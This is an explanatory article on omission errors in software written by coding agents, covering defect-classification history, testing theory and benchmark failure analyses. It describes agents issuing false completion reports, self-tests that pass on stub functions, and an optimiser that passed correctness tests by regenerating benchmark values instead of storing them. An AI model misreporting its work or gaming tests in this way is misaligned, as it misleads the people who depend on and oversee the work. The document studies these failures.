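# Omission errors in AI-produced software: missing requirements, unimplemented components and untested edge cases

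## Background: how delivered software can depart from what was asked

An omission error in software is a required behaviour, component, check or test that is absent from the delivered work. In an ordinary bug, the code exists but works incorrectly. Programmers have always made both kinds of error, and researchers were counting them separately by the early 1980s. The distinction matters for coding agents, AI systems that write software with little supervision, because the person who asked for the software may never read the code. That person has to judge whether anything is missing from a demonstration, some passing tests and a closing message.

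### Coding agents, requirements and tests

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it ends the loop. The software around the model, called the harness, provides its instructions, memory and tools, such as commands to open a file or run a program, and sets the rules for when a run ends. *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple example in which a single agent reads a requirements document, writes the code and tests, runs the tests and repairs whatever fails. The agent is instructed to repeat this process until all the tests it wrote pass, and the harness ends any run that reaches 200 steps.

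A requirement is one checkable statement of what the software must do or respect. Some requirements are implicit, meaning that the software must meet them even though the request doesn't state them. For example, a refund should go to the person who paid. An acceptance criterion is the observable condition under which a requirement counts as met. For the requirement "a manager must approve refunds above 500 dollars", the criterion might be that a 501-dollar refund request stays pending until someone with a manager's login approves it.

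A test is a short program that puts the software into some situation and checks the outcome. The test oracle is whatever decides whether the outcome is right, often an expected value that somebody typed in. Self-tests are tests that an agent writes or chooses for its own work. Hidden tests score the work, and the agent cannot see their source. Zeng and colleagues used both. The agent's self-tests guided the loop, and afterwards a second agent adapted the test suite of the original human-written project, which the first agent had never seen, to the new code.

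### A refund service with eight requirements

Suppose a shop asks a coding agent for a service that handles refunds and lists eight requirements. The agent's tests pass, and it delivers this:

| No. | Requirement | What the delivered code does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff can open a refund request with an order number | Works | Met |
| 2 | The service rejects order numbers that do not exist | Works | Met |
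| 3 | The service logs the date and amount of every refund | Works | Met |
| 4 | A manager must approve any refund above 500 dollars | Contains no approval step; a 900-dollar refund goes straight through | Omission: absent |
| 5 | The customer gets a confirmation email | Has a function called `send_confirmation` that returns "sent" and sends nothing | Omission: stub |
| 6 | Staff can refund an order in parts, up to the price paid | Compares each part with the full price and ignores earlier parts | Omission: edge case |
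| 7 | The service rounds refunds to the nearest cent | Cuts off the extra digits, so 1.999 dollars becomes 1.99 | Incorrect implementation |
| 8 | Customers can claim for 30 days after delivery | The request form accepts claims for 30 days; the payment module refuses them after 14 | Contradictory implementation |

Requirements 4, 5 and 6 are all unmet because of omissions, which differ in size. The code for the manager's approval is missing entirely. The confirmation email is a stub, a function or component that exists by name but has an empty or dummy body. Partial refunds mostly work, but the code doesn't handle an edge case, an unusual but possible input or state. On an 80-dollar order, it allows a second 50-dollar refund after the first because 50 is less than 80, so the customer gets 100 dollars back.

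The rounding is an incorrect implementation, meaning code that attempts a requirement but produces the wrong behaviour. The time limits are a contradictory implementation, meaning that two parts of the delivered work contradict each other, or the work contradicts a stated rule. Read loosely, that definition also covers the rounding, since wrong code always conflicts with its requirement. The label is more useful for cases like requirement 8, where each module looks reasonable until it is compared with the other.

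The list does not include unrequested extras, which are behaviours that no stated or implicit requirement calls for. Giving every refunded customer a ten per cent voucher as well would have been an unrequested extra.

Zeng and colleagues used similar categories to sort the requirements that their agents failed to fulfil: features absent from the code, stubs, code that handles the main case but not required sub-features or edge cases, and complete features that behave incorrectly. By their count, wholly or partly missing work made up about half of the failures. Their scheme has no separate category for contradiction.

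When the run ends, the agent writes a final message. "The refund service is complete" would be a false completion report here, meaning a message that presents unfinished work as finished. A message can also be a false completion report because it doesn't mention a gap, such as a list of working features that doesn't say the manager's approval is missing.

### Where the distinction comes from

*Persistent Software Errors* (Glass, 1981) gave an early reason to treat missing code as a separate class of error. Glass analysed problem reports from large projects, looking for errors that nobody discovered until late in development, for instance once the software was in operation. These errors are the most expensive. The most common kind among them was omitted logic, meaning that the code was less complex than the problem required.

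A year later, Basili and Perricone (1982) gave working definitions of the two classes in *Software Errors and Complexity*. They examined 231 change reports, covering August 1977 to May 1980, for a satellite mission planning program of about 90,000 lines, mostly in Fortran. An error of commission is an incorrect statement in the code, such as multiplying two numbers where the formula needs a different operation. An error of omission comes from "forgetting to include some entity within a module", where a module is a named subroutine or the main program. Examples include writing A = B where the formula is A = B + C, and leaving a required parameter out of a subroutine call.

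Commissions made up 64% of all errors and omissions 35%, but the ratio depended heavily on whether the code was new. Modules written for the project had 52 omissions and 63 commissions, which Basili and Perricone call equal in their conclusions, while modules adapted from earlier projects had 27 omissions and 80 commissions. An agent that builds a service from scratch writes only new modules, so the nearly even split is probably the closer comparison, though a 1970s Fortran team may not be comparable at all. Basili and Perricone also counted only errors found inside existing modules, so their figures include the forgotten "+ C" but not a feature for which nobody wrote a module.

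Reviewers who inspect a requirements document before anyone writes code also divide defects into omissions and commissions, as Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) did in *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*. An omission is information that the document leaves out, and a commission is information in the document that is wrong, ambiguous, inconsistent or superfluous.

IBM made the distinction between missing and incorrect work part of its routine record-keeping. In the scheme set out in *Orthogonal Defect Classification* (ODC) by Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues (1992), the programmer who corrects a defect also labels it according to the correction. It is an assignment defect if the fix changes a few lines that set a value, a checking defect if the program failed to validate data before using it, and a function defect if it affects a significant capability and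 needs a formal design change. The scheme has eight such types, and for each the programmer also notes whether something was missing or incorrect. Chillarege and colleagues preferred this to asking programmers where in the process an error was introduced, which they regarded as closer to an opinion survey than a measurement. In later practice the missing-or-incorrect note became a separate field, the "qualifier", which, as AgileConnection describes it, the person supplying the fix enters when closing the defect.

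The 1992 definition of ODC classifies faulty code as missing or wrong. In *Field Studies on Resilience*, Duraes, Fonseca and colleagues added a third value, extraneous, for code that should not be there. They read the patches for 668 faults found after release in 12 open-source programs, including the Vim text editor and the Linux kernel. Only 18 of the faults (2.7%) were extraneous. This figure is a poor guide to how often programmers add things nobody wanted, because a surplus feature that works would seldom prompt anyone to write a patch.

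Neither version of ODC has a category for contradictions. The programmer who fixes the code for requirement 8 would change a 14 to a 30 in the payment module and record the defect as an incorrect assignment, so the record would not show that two modules had contradicted each other.

### Where the classes blur

Basili and Perricone classified 64% of the errors they studied as errors of commission. Duraes and colleagues found nearly the reverse, classifying 64.2% of faults as missing and 33.1% as wrong. Some of that gap may be real, because Duraes and colleagues looked only at faults that testing had missed and that remained in released programs. Glass had also found that omitted logic dominated among the errors that survive longest. But the two teams also used different rules for what counts as missing.

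Suppose the refund service now sends its emails, but only "if the customer wants email". An order placed by a guest has no customer record, so the program finds null, the marker for "no value", where it expects a customer, and crashes. The repair is to change the condition to "if there is a customer, and the customer wants email". One analyst will call the fault an omission because the check for null was missing, and another will call it a wrong condition because a condition was already there. Duraes and colleagues count a missing part of a logical condition as missing and a wrong logical expression as wrong, but this fault fits both descriptions. Requirement 6 is ambiguous in the same way, because its code can be described either as failing to subtract earlier refunds or as comparing the new refund with the wrong amount.

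This could change the totals considerably. Duraes and colleagues classified 113 checking faults as "missing". If a stricter analyst classified them all as "wrong", the missing share would fall from 64% to 47%, and wrong code would become the larger class. That is the extreme case, since some of the 113 lacked an entire "if" statement and hardly anyone would call those wrong conditions.

People also disagree when they classify defects using the same scheme. In *Exploring Feasibility of Software Defects Orthogonal Classification* (2006), Falessi and Cantone trained 112 second-year students for six hours in the ODC defect types, then gave them 24 short pieces of C++ and Java, each with one planted defect and its fix. On average, 69% of the answers for a defect matched its most frequent label, and the chance that two students labelled the same defect differently was 43%. Students agreed more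 on checking defects (83% chose the most frequent label) than on algorithm defects (48%). The students were novices and were choosing a defect type rather than deciding whether something was missing or incorrect, so these figures do not apply directly to counts of omissions. Falessi and Cantone also summarise two earlier studies with far fewer participants. One found high agreement, and the other found signs of subjectivity. Basili and Perricone warned that another analyst might have interpreted their error categories differently.

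An omission can cause failures elsewhere in the software. If the shop had also asked for a monthly report of managers' approvals, the report would be empty because of the gap at requirement 4. Zeng and colleagues use a separate class for components that fail because they rely on something defective or unbuilt, so their figures for omissions can leave out several failures caused by a single omission.

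### Missing from the specification, the code or the tests

So far, the list of eight requirements has been treated as complete and correct. Duraes and colleagues explicitly make the same assumption about the requirements of the programs they studied. The assumption is convenient because it means only the code can be at fault, but the gap can also lie in the specification (the written statement of what the software must do) or in the tests.

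If the shop had never written down requirement 4, the agent's code would match the specification on this point, but the service would still pay out 900 dollars without approval. Whether that is an omission depends on whether approval counts as an implicit requirement. It probably does not, because only the shop could know about a limit of 500 dollars. In contrast, any programmer could infer without being told that refunds should not add up to more than the price paid. Many cases fall between these two, and whoever classifies the errors for a study has to use judgement.

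Basili and Perricone attributed 48% of the errors in the satellite program to requirements or functional specifications that were "incorrect or misinterpreted", a category that combines faulty documents with programmers' misreadings of correct ones. Other schemes separate defects by where they originated. *Defect Classification and Defect Types Revisited* (2008) describes one that records the type of document in which a defect originated and whether the content was missing, unclear or wrong. Freie Universität Berlin's *On Defect Taxonomies* defines a defect as a deviation from the nearest correct document, whether that is a requirements description, a test plan or source code. By that definition, the payment module is at fault in the case of requirement 8, because it deviates from the shop's written 30-day rule. If the shop had never written the rule down, one could say only that the two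 modules were inconsistent.

Tests, like code, can fall short of the specification. *The Verification Horizon*, by Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), argues that a test is always a stand-in for what people want, and that people often discover an expectation only when a result violates it. When selecting programming tasks to train coding agents, the team therefore judges separately whether the instruction makes the task clear and whether the tests match the instruction. Some instructions are only a few words long or point to a private Slack discussion, and some tests check behaviour unrelated to the task or require a typo in the output. The team's automated judge agreed with human annotators less on whether the tests matched the instruction than on clarity, because it had to infer from the source code what the tests covered.

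Code coverage, the share of existing lines or branches that a test suite executes, is easy to confuse with requirement coverage, the share of requirements that have at least one test derived from them. Suppose the agent's suite for the refund service has tests for requirements 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6. Its requirement coverage is five out of eight, whatever share of the lines those tests run. A requirement also counts as covered even if its test is weak. The email test passes because it checks that `send_confirmation` returns "sent", and the test for partial refunds tries only one partial refund.

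Traceability means recording which code and tests are meant to satisfy each requirement. In such a record for the refund service, the row for the manager's approval would be blank, and anyone reading the list would notice. The row for the confirmation email would name a function and a passing test.

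## Theory: why running or reading the code does not show what is missing

The agent's tests for the refund service all pass, although the service meets only three of its eight requirements. More tests would help only if the person choosing them looked beyond the code. Tests chosen by reading the code cover only code that exists, and there is no code for the manager's approval. Researchers worked out this reasoning in the 1970s while trying to establish what a set of passing tests proves.

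### The missing-path argument

Goodenough and Gerhart asked when a successful test shows that a program is free of errors. Their theory, in *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), depends on the idea of a test criterion, a rule that decides which sets of tests count as thorough. "Run every line at least once" is such a rule. Zhu, Hall and May (1997), in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, explain the two properties that Goodenough and Gerhart wanted a criterion to have:

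- A criterion is reliable if all the test sets that satisfy it agree, so that a program that passes one of them passes them all.
- A criterion is valid if, for every error in the program, at least one test set that satisfies the criterion exposes the error.

If a criterion is both valid and reliable, passing one test set that satisfies it proves that the program has no errors. Suppose the program passes such a set but still contains an error. Because the criterion is valid, some other set that satisfies it exposes the error, so the program fails that set. But because the criterion is reliable, a program that passes one such set passes them all, which is a contradiction.

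"Run every line" is valid but not reliable in the refund example. Suppose the missing approval is the only fault in the refund service, and the tester knows all eight requirements. One test set runs every line and includes a 900-dollar refund, which fails because the money goes out without approval. Another also runs every line but includes no refund above 100 dollars, and it passes. The criterion is valid here because a set that meets it exposes the error, but it is unreliable because both sets meet it and give different results. If the code had contained lines for refunds above 500 dollars, however badly written, the tester would have needed such a refund to run them. Because those lines are missing, the tester can run every line without one.

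Running every path, meaning every route through the program's decisions, does not reveal the omission either, because the missing path is not one of them. As Gerhart (1976) recounts in *Development of a Methodology for Classifying Software Errors*, the 1975 paper divided control flow errors into missing paths, inappropriate path selection, and inappropriate or missing actions. The approval is a missing path. The confirmation email is a missing action, since every refund goes through `send_confirmation`, which does nothing. A missing action is easier to discover. A tester who checks the customer's inbox will notice the missing email after any refund, but will notice the missing approval only after a refund above 500 dollars.

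Howden (1976) proved in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy* that no effective testing strategy is reliable for all programs. A strategy is reliable if its tests always reveal an error when the program has one. According to Zhu and colleagues, researchers then turned to practical approximations.

The textbook chapter *Structural Testing* (2007) illustrates what it calls a missing path fault with an 18-statement function that decodes text encoded by a web browser. The function turns a plus sign into a space, and a percent sign followed by two hexadecimal digits into the corresponding character. Suppose the specification also requires it to skip control characters, such as the carriage return, but it has no code to do so. Two of the chapter's test suites run all 18 statements. One happens to contain `%0D`, the code for a carriage return, so a tester who knew the requirement could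 spot the fault in the output. The other contains no control characters and would pass.

### Code coverage and requirement coverage as ratios

Zhu and colleagues distinguish criteria based on the program from criteria based on its specification. Code coverage belongs to the first kind and is calculated as a share of the lines in the delivered code. Requirement coverage belongs to the second and is calculated as a share of the requirements on the list.

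Suppose the refund service has 200 lines of code, and the agent writes its tests by reading that code and ignores the shop's list. The code turns 1.999 dollars into 1.99, so the agent writes a test that expects 1.99. The tests run all 200 lines and pass. The first row of the table shows the two ratios for this case, and each later row makes a separate change to it.

| Situation | Code coverage | Requirement coverage |
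|---|---|---|
| The agent writes all its tests from the code | 200/200 = 100% | 0/8 = 0% |
| A tester replaces them with one test per requirement, which leaves 30 lines of error handling unused | 170/200 = 85% | 8/8 = 100% |
| The agent adds 20 lines for the manager's approval and no new test | 200/220 = 91% | 0/8 = 0% |

In the second row, a well-chosen test for each requirement would fail for five of the eight, which is what the shop needs to know. In the third row, the service improves but its code coverage falls. Omitted code isn't counted in the denominator of the coverage ratio, so an agent with a target of 100% could reach it more easily by leaving the approval out.

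Tests derived only from the requirements also have gaps. *Structural Testing* gives the example of a hash table, a way of storing entries in which two entries sometimes compete for the same slot. A specification would normally leave the choice of storage to the programmer, so nobody reading it would think to test such a collision, but a tester trying to run every line of code would have to. The chapter therefore recommends deriving tests from the specification, then using code coverage to find what they missed. In the refund service, lines that no requirement's test runs might be code for a voucher that nobody requested.

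Code coverage can also reveal a small omission if the decision around it is still there. In the chapter's example, the decoding function is missing the line that copies ordinary characters. One test suite runs every remaining statement but takes only seven of the eight branches, because its inputs contain no ordinary character. To reach the eighth branch, a tester would have to add an ordinary character, and would then see that the function does not copy it. The refund service contains no decision about 500 dollars, so branch coverage would not reveal the missing approval.

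### What it takes to find each kind of departure

To find an incorrect implementation, a tester needs an oracle that does not just repeat what the code does, and an input for which the right and wrong answers differ. A refund of 10 dollars, for example, comes out the same whether the service rounds or cuts off digits. Morell and Hamlet (1981), in *Error Propagation and Elimination in Computer Programs*, describe a program that should return the larger of two numbers, a and b. It returns a if a is larger and −a otherwise. Together, the inputs (1, −1) and (−1, 1) run every statement, branch and path, and both give the correct answer, 1, but for (2, 5) the program returns −2 instead of 5.

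A reader can find a contradiction by comparing two statements that are both present, such as the 30-day and 14-day limits. The reader needs the shop's list only to decide which one to change.

When code omits a requirement, the reader has no wrong line to find and no second statement to compare. To notice that large refunds are missing an approval step, the reader needs a list of requirements that somebody made independently of the code. If the agent writes its list afterwards by describing what it built, the list will omit the approval too. The list can be informal, such as a tester's knowledge that refunds should not exceed the price paid. Stubs are a partial exception, because a name like `send_confirmation` records an intention that a reader can compare with the function's body.

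### Mutation testing and static analysis

Mutation testing measures a test suite by planting small faults in the program and checking whether the tests fail. Each altered copy of the program is a mutant, and the mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests detect, leaving out any that behave exactly like the original. One mutant of the refund service might change "at most the full price" to "less than the full price". Only a test that refunds exactly the full price can detect this change, so if the mutant goes undetected, that edge case is untested. Another mutant might delete the line that writes the log. If all the tests still pass, the suite runs that line without checking the log.

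However, every mutant is a variation of the delivered code. Morell and Hamlet explain that the method assumes a competent programmer wrote the code and that it is close to correct. To limit the number of mutants, users commonly rule out inserting arbitrary statements or arbitrarily changing the program's flow. So none of the refund service's mutants has an approval step, and a test suite can detect them all without trying a refund above 500 dollars.

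Mutation testing can do better with very small omissions. Suppose a programmer writes A = B where the correct formula is A = B + C, which Basili and Perricone counted as an omission. Users of mutation testing allow one expression to replace another of limited size, so the correct program may well be one of the mutants. A suite that detects this mutant must contain a test on which the two versions give different results, and the programmer's version gives the wrong one.

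Morell and Hamlet also discuss linear domain testing, which looks for inputs that follow the wrong path through a program. One of the assumptions they list for it is that no paths are missing.

Static analysis tools read code without running it and look for patterns that usually indicate a mistake. A 2026 O'Reilly article on AI-driven development describes a web endpoint (an address where a service accepts requests) that lets any logged-in user delete any other user's data. Nobody had written down that only administrators may delete data. The code is clean, and the article argues that no static analyser or AI code reviewer will find such a fault from the code alone.

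That is true of a tool with no relevant rule, but a team can supply one, such as "every endpoint must check the caller's permission". The tool can then report any endpoint without a check. This works because the rule comes from outside the code, like a requirement that applies in many places. Similarly, a rule against functions that only return a fixed value would catch `send_confirmation`. However, the tool checks only what the rule states. If the refund endpoint checks that the caller is a member of staff, it satisfies the permission rule, and a 900-dollar refund still goes through without a manager's approval.

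The O'Reilly article also claims that structural analysis cannot detect about half of all security defects, but this is weak evidence about omissions. The article relies partly on a 2006 estimate that half of security defects are design flaws, which need not be omissions. It also cites Charoenwet and colleagues, who ran five static analysis tools on 815 code changes that contributed to real vulnerabilities. The tools missed 22% entirely, but the article does not report how many of those involved a missing check.

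### When the list is incomplete

The main objection to relying on an independent list is that it can have gaps too. If the shop had forgotten to write down the manager's approval, tests for the other seven requirements would give 100% requirement coverage (7/7).

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, develop this objection for coding agents. In their account, an agent revises a program until an evaluator, such as a test suite, accepts it. The evaluator checks the program against the recorded requirements, under a model of the environment in which the program will run. "Model" here means a set of assumptions about things like inputs, workloads and outside services. The program can then disappoint its users because of any of three gaps:

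- The evaluation gap: the evaluator accepts a program that breaks a recorded requirement. The shop wrote down the approval rule, but no test tries a refund above 500 dollars.
- The requirement gap: the recorded requirements differ from what people want. The shop never wrote the approval rule down.
- The model gap: the assumed environment differs from the real one. The tests use a substitute mail server that accepts every message, while the real server limits how many the shop can send in an hour.

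Krentsel and colleagues argue that the evaluation gap can in principle be closed, for example by formally proving that the program meets its recorded requirements under the model. All five failures in the refund service fall in this gap, because they break requirements already on the shop's list.

In their view, nobody can generally certify that the other two gaps are closed. People can often judge a particular behaviour without being able to state the general rule, and some expectations emerge only in use, as the Qwen Team also argued. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of someone who sees the need for human approval only after an agent has processed its first four-figure refund. Checking every situation that might matter would require a complete description of the world the software runs in, which keeps changing. The exceptions are tightly bounded problems. A circuit that adds two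 8-bit numbers has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs and one right answer for each, so a list of inputs and answers can completely specify its arithmetic, though not its speed or power consumption.

Narrowing the model gap does not necessarily narrow the requirement gap. If the testers make their substitute mail server refuse some messages, they will learn what the service does when an email fails, but not what the shop wants it to do.

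The objection limits what a list can prove, but it does not make checks derived from the code any better at finding omissions. A tester working from a list with seven of the eight requirements would still know to test the confirmation email and partial refunds, but could not conclude that nothing is missing. Krentsel and colleagues offer arguments and individual cases, but do not measure how often real lists leave out something important.

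Gerhart had met the same problem while studying errors in published papers on programming methods. She thought testing was unlikely to expose a faulty specification, because testers would compare the program's output with that same specification. She suggested looking for an absurd program that satisfies the specification but defeats its purpose. For the refund service, one such program pays every refund to the employee who opened the request. It could meet all eight requirements, because none of them specifies that the money should go to the customer.

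Krentsel and colleagues describe an automated optimiser that produced such a program. Its task was to speed up a key-value store, a database that saves values and returns them on request. The new version regenerated the benchmark's predictable values on request instead of saving them. It passed every correctness test and achieved about six times the throughput. Nobody had written down that the store must keep whatever its users give it, and the benchmark's values were unrealistically predictable, so both the requirements and the model were flawed.

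Krentsel and colleagues likewise recommend that reviewers search for programs that satisfy the requirements while defeating their intent. They argue that adding automated reviewers is not enough if all of them work from the same requirements and assumptions. New information has to come from people who know what they want from the software, or from its behaviour in use.

Old complaints from users can be one source of requirements. An AI tool described in the O'Reilly article derived requirements for Gson, Google's library for reading the JSON data format, from its users' issue reports. The tool found that Gson silently accepted duplicate keys when the first value was null, and the project merged a fix. This is a single success, reported by the person who built the tool. The tool also lists behaviours it observes in the source code, but these cannot reveal a requirement that nobody implemented.

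## Failure analyses of benchmark runs: how much is missing and how much is wrong

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the results. Benchmarks provide the independent lists of requirements that researchers need to count what an agent left out. In a failure analysis, researchers go through the tasks that agents failed and sort the failures by kind. Zeng and colleagues did this in November 2025 for their benchmark, E2EDevBench. Several later analyses cover newer models, but few separate missing work from wrong work as clearly.

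### Rebuilding fifty Python projects

Zeng and colleagues took 50 projects from PyPI, the public index of Python packages, choosing ten from each quarter between early 2024 and early 2025. The average project has 19 files, about 2,000 lines of code and 120 tests. For each project, a language model read the source code and drafted a requirements document, which people then corrected. The agents had to build the project from that document alone. The requirements describe finished projects, so human programmers had already met all of them, and the benchmark has no human failure rate to compare with the agents'.

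Some earlier benchmarks gave agents the tests or a skeleton of the code, which told them what components to build. Others measured completeness by searching the code for placeholders such as "TODO". The refund service would score well on that measure because its `send_confirmation` function contains no "TODO" and its approval step was never written, which leaves no code to search.

Zeng and colleagues instead had a model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge whether each requirement was implemented, based on the agent's code, the requirements document and the test results. The model repeated this three times, and a requirement counted as met only if the model marked it as implemented every time.

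To check the model's judgments, three computer science graduate students assessed 546 requirements from ten of the delivered projects. The model agreed with individual students on 76% to 84% of the requirements, almost as often as the students agreed with one another (78% to 88%). Some of this agreement could be due to chance, since two raters who guessed would agree about half the time when about half the requirements are met.

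The study compared three workflows, all built on the same tools and each run with two models:

| Workflow | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent writes, tests and repairs the code | 43.0% | 48.5% | 45.7% |
| A developer agent writes the code, then a tester agent tests and repairs it | 53.5% | 45.5% | 49.5% |
| A designer agent writes a plan first, then a developer and a tester follow | 32.8% | 22.6% | 27.7% |

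The percentages are the share of requirements met. For the best result, 53.5%, Zeng and colleagues' counts work out at about 58 requirements per project. The judge ruled all three times that the best agents met 31 of these and missed 16, and it contradicted itself on the remaining 11 or so. Zeng and colleagues therefore overstate the failures when they say that the other half of the requirements remained unfulfilled, since 28% were clearly unmet and 19% were undecided.

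The agents' own tests revealed little of this. In an average run, 93% of them passed, compared with 60% of the tests that a separate agent adapted from the original projects. The adapted tests ran slightly fewer lines of the delivered code (142 against 156) but produced ten times as many failures, which fits the missing-path argument. Some of the extra failures may be the adapting agent's mistakes, since it had to fit old tests to code with a different structure.

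### What the unmet requirements had in common

Zeng and colleagues then randomly sampled 1,000 unmet requirements from the Gemini 2.5 Pro runs, across all three workflows. They used a language model to suggest a class for each failure, and people corrected the suggestions.

| Class of failure | Share of unmet requirements |
|---|---|
| Absent from the code | 32.4% |
| Incomplete | 18.1% |
| – stub | 6.4% |
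| – missing sub-feature or edge case | 11.7% |
| Incorrect | 34.1% |
| – flawed core logic | 17.7% |
| – wrong interface or structure | 10.4% |
| – wrong output format | 6.0% |
| Blocked by a failure elsewhere | 15.3% |

Zeng and colleagues put incomplete work at 21.7% in their text but at 18.1% in their table. The table is probably right, because its four main classes add up to 99.9%, whereas they would add up to 103.5% with the figure from the text.

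Absent and incomplete work together make up 50.5% of the failures, and incorrect work is the largest of the four main classes. These figures support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that agents fail mainly through omission and poor validation, and much less through errors in the code.

Zeng and colleagues count blocked requirements with the omissions, which raises the missing share from 50.5% to 65.8%. But a feature that an agent built wrongly can block others just as a missing one can, and when Zeng and colleagues classify root causes, they define blocked requirements as the result of an incorrect implementation elsewhere. If all of them were counted as incorrect work, the split would be 50.5% missing and 49.4% incorrect. Leaving them out gives about 60% missing and 40% incorrect.

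The split also depends on how the analysts classified edge cases. Missing sub-features or edge cases make up 11.7% of failures, and many of these are probably as ambiguous as the partial refunds in the refund service. If a stricter analyst counted them all as incorrect work, incorrect work would account for 45.8% of failures and missing work for 38.8%. The graduate students' agreement figures do not show whether the failures were classified correctly, because the students judged only whether each requirement was met.

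A share of failures is also different from a share of requirements. If the sample came from the requirements that all three judgements marked as unmet, then out of every 100 requirements given to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the three workflows on average:

- met 43
- left out 12 entirely
- built 7 incompletely
- built 13 incorrectly
- failed 6 because of another failure
- left 20 on which the judge was undecided

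(The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.) By this estimate, an agent was about as likely to build a requirement incorrectly as to ignore it.

Zeng and colleagues also assigned each failure a root cause by reading the record of the agent's run:

| Stage | Root cause | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Planning (55.8%) | Overlooked the requirement | 27.9% |
| | Misunderstood or oversimplified it | 22.2% |
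| | Made an early design decision that ruled it out | 5.6% |
| Execution (38.6%) | Could not meet it because another feature was wrong | 21.0% |
| | Built only the ordinary case | 12.5% |
| | Could not solve a technical problem | 3.2% |
| | Lost track of a task during a long run | 1.9% |
| Verification (5.7%) | Wrote tests too simple or incomplete to reveal the flaw | 5.7% |

The figure for technical problems is strikingly low at 3.2%, although the text gives it as 5.6%. Either figure implies that the agents could usually have written the missing code if they had tried.

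The table gives less support to the claim about poor validation, since verification accounts for only 5.7% of failures. That share may be low because the table allows only one cause per failure. If an agent overlooks the manager's approval in its plan and then never tests for it, it has made two mistakes, but the table records only one. Every failure in the sample got past whatever checks the agent ran, so weak verification presumably contributed to many more than 5.7% of them.

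### How a plan can displace the requirements

The designer workflow did worst with both models. The developer agent in that workflow received both the designer's plan and the original requirements document, so it had at least as much information as the developer in the two-agent workflow. Zeng and colleagues suggest that it treated the plan as authoritative and made less use of the document. Anything the designer left out or misread then carried through to the finished code.

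Suppose a designer agent plans the refund service as a request form, a payment module, a log and an email function, but leaves out the manager's approval that the shop required. A developer who builds all four parts has completed the plan, but the service still lacks the approval because the developer worked from the agent's shorter list instead of the shop's.

This explanation is plausible, but Zeng and colleagues did not test it. They could have given the developer a plan that covered every requirement, or taken away the requirements document to see whether that made a difference. Their figures are also consistent with another explanation. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the designer workflow produced about as much code as the two-agent workflow (345 lines against 328) but spread it over twice as many files, so the plan may have led the developer to focus on structure.

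They offer a similar explanation for the single agent's results. It wrote its first test at step 12 on average, compared with step 28 in the two-agent workflow, and they think it then focused on repairing small failures and lost track of the full list of requirements. But separating development from testing helped only Gemini 2.5 Pro. With Flash, the single agent met more requirements than the pair did, so this probably doesn't explain why single agents omit things in general.

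When working alone, Flash did better than Pro, although Pro is the stronger model. Flash used an average of 153 of its 200 permitted steps, while Pro used 80. Zeng and colleagues suspect that Pro tends to decide too early that it has finished. The step limit can't explain why the average Pro run stopped with more than half of the requirements not confirmed as met.

Repeating a run with the same model also changes which requirements the agents meet. In three runs of the two-agent workflow with Pro, they met 796 requirements every time and another 526 only once. Some of that variation will come from the judge. The rest means that agents can leave out requirements they are able to meet.

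### Missing changes in newer models

Gemini 2.5 is old by late-2026 standards, so current systems may leave out less. In *WideSWE*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on changes that affect several repositories at once. A repository is the folder that holds a project's code and its history. One task is to add the same feature to the company Sentry's Go, Python and Ruby libraries, which are in separate repositories. The benchmark has 120 such tasks from real projects, and an agent succeeds at a task only if every affected repository passes its hidden tests.

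The best combination of model and harness, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex CLI, completed 42.5% of the tasks. In 83% of the tasks, it completed the work in at least one repository. In the Sentry task, it added the feature to the Go library but left the libraries for the other two languages unchanged.

Wang and colleagues classified the failed runs by how far the agent had got:

| Model and harness | Did not recognise a needed change | Recognised it but did not deliver it | Edited every repository and still failed |
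|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex CLI | 37.7% | 2.9% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Code | 30.9% | 1.2% | 67.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 25.6% | 6.4% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Code | 37.4% | 52.3% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Code | 30.7% | 8.0% | 61.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, Claude Code | 21.3% | 5.3% | 73.3% |
| GLM 5.3, Claude Code | 30.2% | 9.4% | 60.4% |

Failures in the first two columns are omissions, because at least one repository lacks a change it needs. They make up between 27% and 41% of failures for every system except Gemini 3.8 Flash. These figures are minimums, because the last column also includes runs in which the agent fixed one repository fully but made only part of the necessary change in another. The last column also includes incorrect work. In another Sentry task, the agent made the sending and receiving programs exchange the name of an error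 as plain text, when the task required structured information. The agent's own tests also used plain text, so they passed.

Gemini 3.8 Flash is an outlier because it often identified what to do but never did it. In four out of five of its undelivered cases, it was still investigating, planning or running preparatory checks when the run ended. In one task, it planned how a client program should compress its requests and how the server should handle them, then kept studying the configuration and implemented neither.

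In an experiment that bears on the cause, Wang and colleagues also let GPT-5.6 Sol work on 89 tasks with the same prompt, either on all the repositories together or on each affected repository separately. An agent placed in a single repository does not have to work out that it needs a change. Working separately mostly recovered work that the agent had omitted when it worked on the repositories together, and the success rate on bug fixes rose from 34% to 45%.

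For new features, however, the success rate fell from 43% to 32%, partly because the agent could no longer consult related code in the other repositories. Overall, the joint runs solved 36 tasks and the separate runs solved 32. The separate runs also made about three times as many requests to the model. Limiting the code an agent can see can therefore prevent one kind of omission, but it also removes information the agent needs for other work.

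### Features that exist only on the surface

In *SWE-Recreation*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rebuild a working website or Android app after using it. The agents could look at the screen, click and type, but could not read any code. A judge, GPT-6 Astra, then tried each workflow on a list in the rebuilt version, such as creating an object and finding it again in another view. The agents never saw this list.

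The judge graded each requirement as full, partial, placeholder or broken. The best of five systems, Moonshot's Kimi K3 in its own harness, fully reproduced 22.9% of the requirements. Another 52.2% were partial, 15.9% were placeholders and 9.0% were broken. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, the lowest scorer, fully reproduced 5.2% and left 21.1% as placeholders.

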